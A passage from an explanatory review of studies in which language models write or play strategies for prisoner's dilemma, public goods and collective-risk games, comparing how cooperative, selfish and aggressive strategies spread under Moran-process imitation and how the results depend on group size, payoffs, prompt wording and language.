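GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both kinds of study, so a change of model alone can't explain the different results. Its aggressive strategies took over only 2% of balanced Default populations in Zúñiga Bolívar's May study, but its selfish strategies made up 65% of the final population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game, with groups of 64. The copying rule is also an unlikely cause, because with ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, aggression still stays below its baseline under pairwise imitation, starting from four of twelve players.

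The group games last 20 rounds instead of 1,000, but that is still long enough for reciprocity between two players. In 20-round matches, the two-type formula gives four constant defectors only a 2% chance of taking over from eight tit-for-tat players.

Group size has much stronger support, because Willis and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and the copying rule the same. Collective users were rarer in the larger groups in all three games. The assistants' programs receive only the number of players who cooperated in the last round. In a pair, that count identifies a defector, but a player who retaliates in a group of 64 also punishes up to 62 players who cooperated.

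The labels also differ. A selfish player in a long two-player match has good reason to cooperate, so a model asked for a *selfish* strategy there might write something like tit-for-tat. The word "aggressive" implies more hostility. If the selfish strategies did cooperate in two-player matches, the two sets of results wouldn't conflict.

Researchers could test this by asking for selfish and collective strategies for a two-player version of the public goods game. They would have to lower the multiplier, because if contributions are doubled and split between two players, each player gets back every point they put in, and there is no dilemma. With a multiplier of 1.5, a player would get back 0.75 points for each point contributed.

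### Paying to prevent a disaster that can't happen

Cooperation is weaker evidence of good judgement if a model cooperates whatever the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested for this by having six copies of a model play together while raising the risk of catastrophe from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with ten games at each level. If players care about average payoff, the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50%, and an average of 20 out of 40 units per player when it is higher.

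Four of the five models, all except Grok 4.20, contributed about the same at every positive risk. Their average contribution differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below and above 50%. By comparison, human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A strong aversion to losing everything could explain paying at a 10% risk, but it can't explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk.

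| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | At zero risk, told that only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

The prompt used for the third column also replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones. Neutral wording alone barely changed the contributions, so the stated goal caused the difference. Even with that goal, Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 units at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and an equal share at 90% (20.1).

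For some models, misunderstanding the odds doesn't seem to be the main problem. When asked separately whether paying or keeping the money earns more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but then contributed the same amounts as before.

The models reacted to their partners, but rarely in the best way. The researchers had each model play with five scripted players and worked out its best response. The models played only 186 of 1,000 such games perfectly, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share that most models tend to contribute anyway. When its partners always contributed the maximum, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the group's success was certain.

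A group of Gemini agents therefore seems to choose wisely at 90% risk, but it would behave the same way at 10%. The Moran studies can't detect this rigidity because they never change the payoffs. Willis and colleagues or Zúñiga Bolívar could look for it by requesting strategies for several match lengths and checking whether shorter matches lead to more defection.

### Are the strategies just textbook answers?

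Decades of books and papers discuss the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that writes tit-for-tat may be reproducing it from its training data. Prompts that disguised the game in the 2025 study still produced textbook strategies, perhaps because the model learned the rules before finalising its plan. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that the game is over-represented in training data, because the models they tested did best in it.

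Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorized material less useful. But the idea that players should defect more when a match is likely to end soon is standard textbook material, so Gemini's good play in the 75% tournament could come from reasoning, from applying what it had read, or from both.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) called the moves L and R and never named the game. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited, a strategy known as Forgiver. GPT-4o cooperated only in the first round and after mutual cooperation. The prompt still had the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which might be enough for a model to recognise the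 game.

Some models' choices depend more on what the actions are called than on the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that three larger open models cooperated in all 50 rounds when they had to answer directly, even though the prompt said that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the automatic cooperation. In a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, the researchers could shift the choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation by adjusting one component of the model's internal activity.

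This can't explain all cooperation, because the newer models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated without those words. Step-by-step reasoning also made the larger open models defect more. Strategies that start as prose plans may therefore depend less on a single word, although asking for a "cooperative" strategy puts that word back in the prompt.

A stricter test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split 100 points and a responder accepts or rejects. Normally, both get nothing if the responder rejects. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting and so should turn down anything lower. Of twelve open models, only the one trained for reasoning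 set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. All twelve ran on a single consumer graphics card, so leading models may do much better.

A similar test would work for written strategies. If exploiting a cooperator earned 8 points instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players would still earn 3. A library full of tit-for-tat would then suggest that the model was recalling a familiar strategy, while turn-taking would suggest that it had used the payoffs.

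Memorization isn't necessarily a flaw if the aim is to predict what assistants will do, because deployed assistants were trained on the same texts. The problem is that memorized answers may not transfer to practical situations. A dispute over server capacity doesn't come with a payoff table, and the collective-risk results suggest that models may fall back on a simple habit such as contributing an equal share.

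### Who decides to be aggressive?

In the Moran studies, the prompt assigns the model's attitude. A win for cooperation therefore means that prompts asking for cooperation produced more successful strategies. It does not show whether the model would choose to cooperate without being told to. This is a serious objection to calling a model cooperative, but not to the studies' original purpose, because Willis and colleagues wanted to compare how well models carry out different instructions.

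The neutral attitude comes closest to an unprompted choice, and it usually produces play similar to that under the cooperative attitude. But small additions to a prompt can change a model's behaviour completely. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to constant or almost constant defection.

Tewolde and colleagues gave their models the same goal and still saw a lot of cooperation in repeated games. Pal and colleagues demanded a single letter with no explanation, while Tewolde and colleagues let most of their models reason first. That can't be the full explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.65 in the repeated games even without reasoning, the highest of the six. The models and the rest of the prompts also differed.

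Language also affects the results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that did relatively well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* let prompts evolve for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, but the Hindi populations drifted towards defection. An equilibrium share therefore describes a model and a prompt together, and a company would need to test the prompts and languages its customers use.

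### Do people copy whoever earns most?

None of these experiments involved real people choosing assistants. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and all preferences unrelated to payoff. They present the results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions.

Switching costs might seem to protect unsuccessful types, but they can do the opposite. Suppose every user in pairwise imitation switches as if the other assistant earned c points less than it really does. Fewer people switch, and those who do are less likely to pick something worse. As c grows, the ratio of losing an aggressor to gaining one approaches

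rᵢ = e^(−2β(fᵢ − gᵢ)),

which is the same as doubling the selection intensity β. With ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs, average payoffs and β = 1, the chance that four aggressors take over a group of twelve falls from 9% towards 2%. The process also becomes much slower, so a real market might change before it finished.

If one aggressive user and one cooperative user are loyal, meaning they never switch, neither attitude can reach fixation, and researchers would have to report the long-run mix instead. If only aggressive users are loyal, aggression eventually takes over however little it earns, although this could take impractically long in a large population. Whether copying by payoff is a good approximation therefore depends on how customers behave, which surveys or sales data could show.

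### Mixed providers and newer models

The Moran studies of the prisoner's dilemma build each population from one model's strategies, but real assistants will meet assistants from other companies. Mixed groups can behave very differently. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, one Qwen agent made 19 of 30 otherwise all-Gemini groups miss the target. Groups of Claude or Grok agents still reached the target with a Qwen agent among them because they contributed more than they needed to.

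In the mixed population that Willis et al. simulated in 2026, the model with the most users depended on the game. With groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini led in the public goods and collective-risk games, but Claude Haiku 4.5 led in the common-pool game. Researchers could mix libraries in the same way in a Moran process, starting with the strategies that Willis et al. and Zúñiga Bolívar have published.

The tested models are well behind the best ones available. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested is GPT-5.6 Luna, and many of the others are small, cheap versions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in an October 2026 prisoner's dilemma experiment. Cost is a good reason to use weaker models in live play, but a library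 needs only 75 strategies, so researchers could test a new model soon after its release.

The results could well be different for newer models. In the one-shot games, the recent models defected where GPT-4o often cooperated. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a match would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. If later models follow incentives more closely, they should cooperate in long matches with one partner and contribute less in large anonymous groups, which would widen the gap between the two sets of results.
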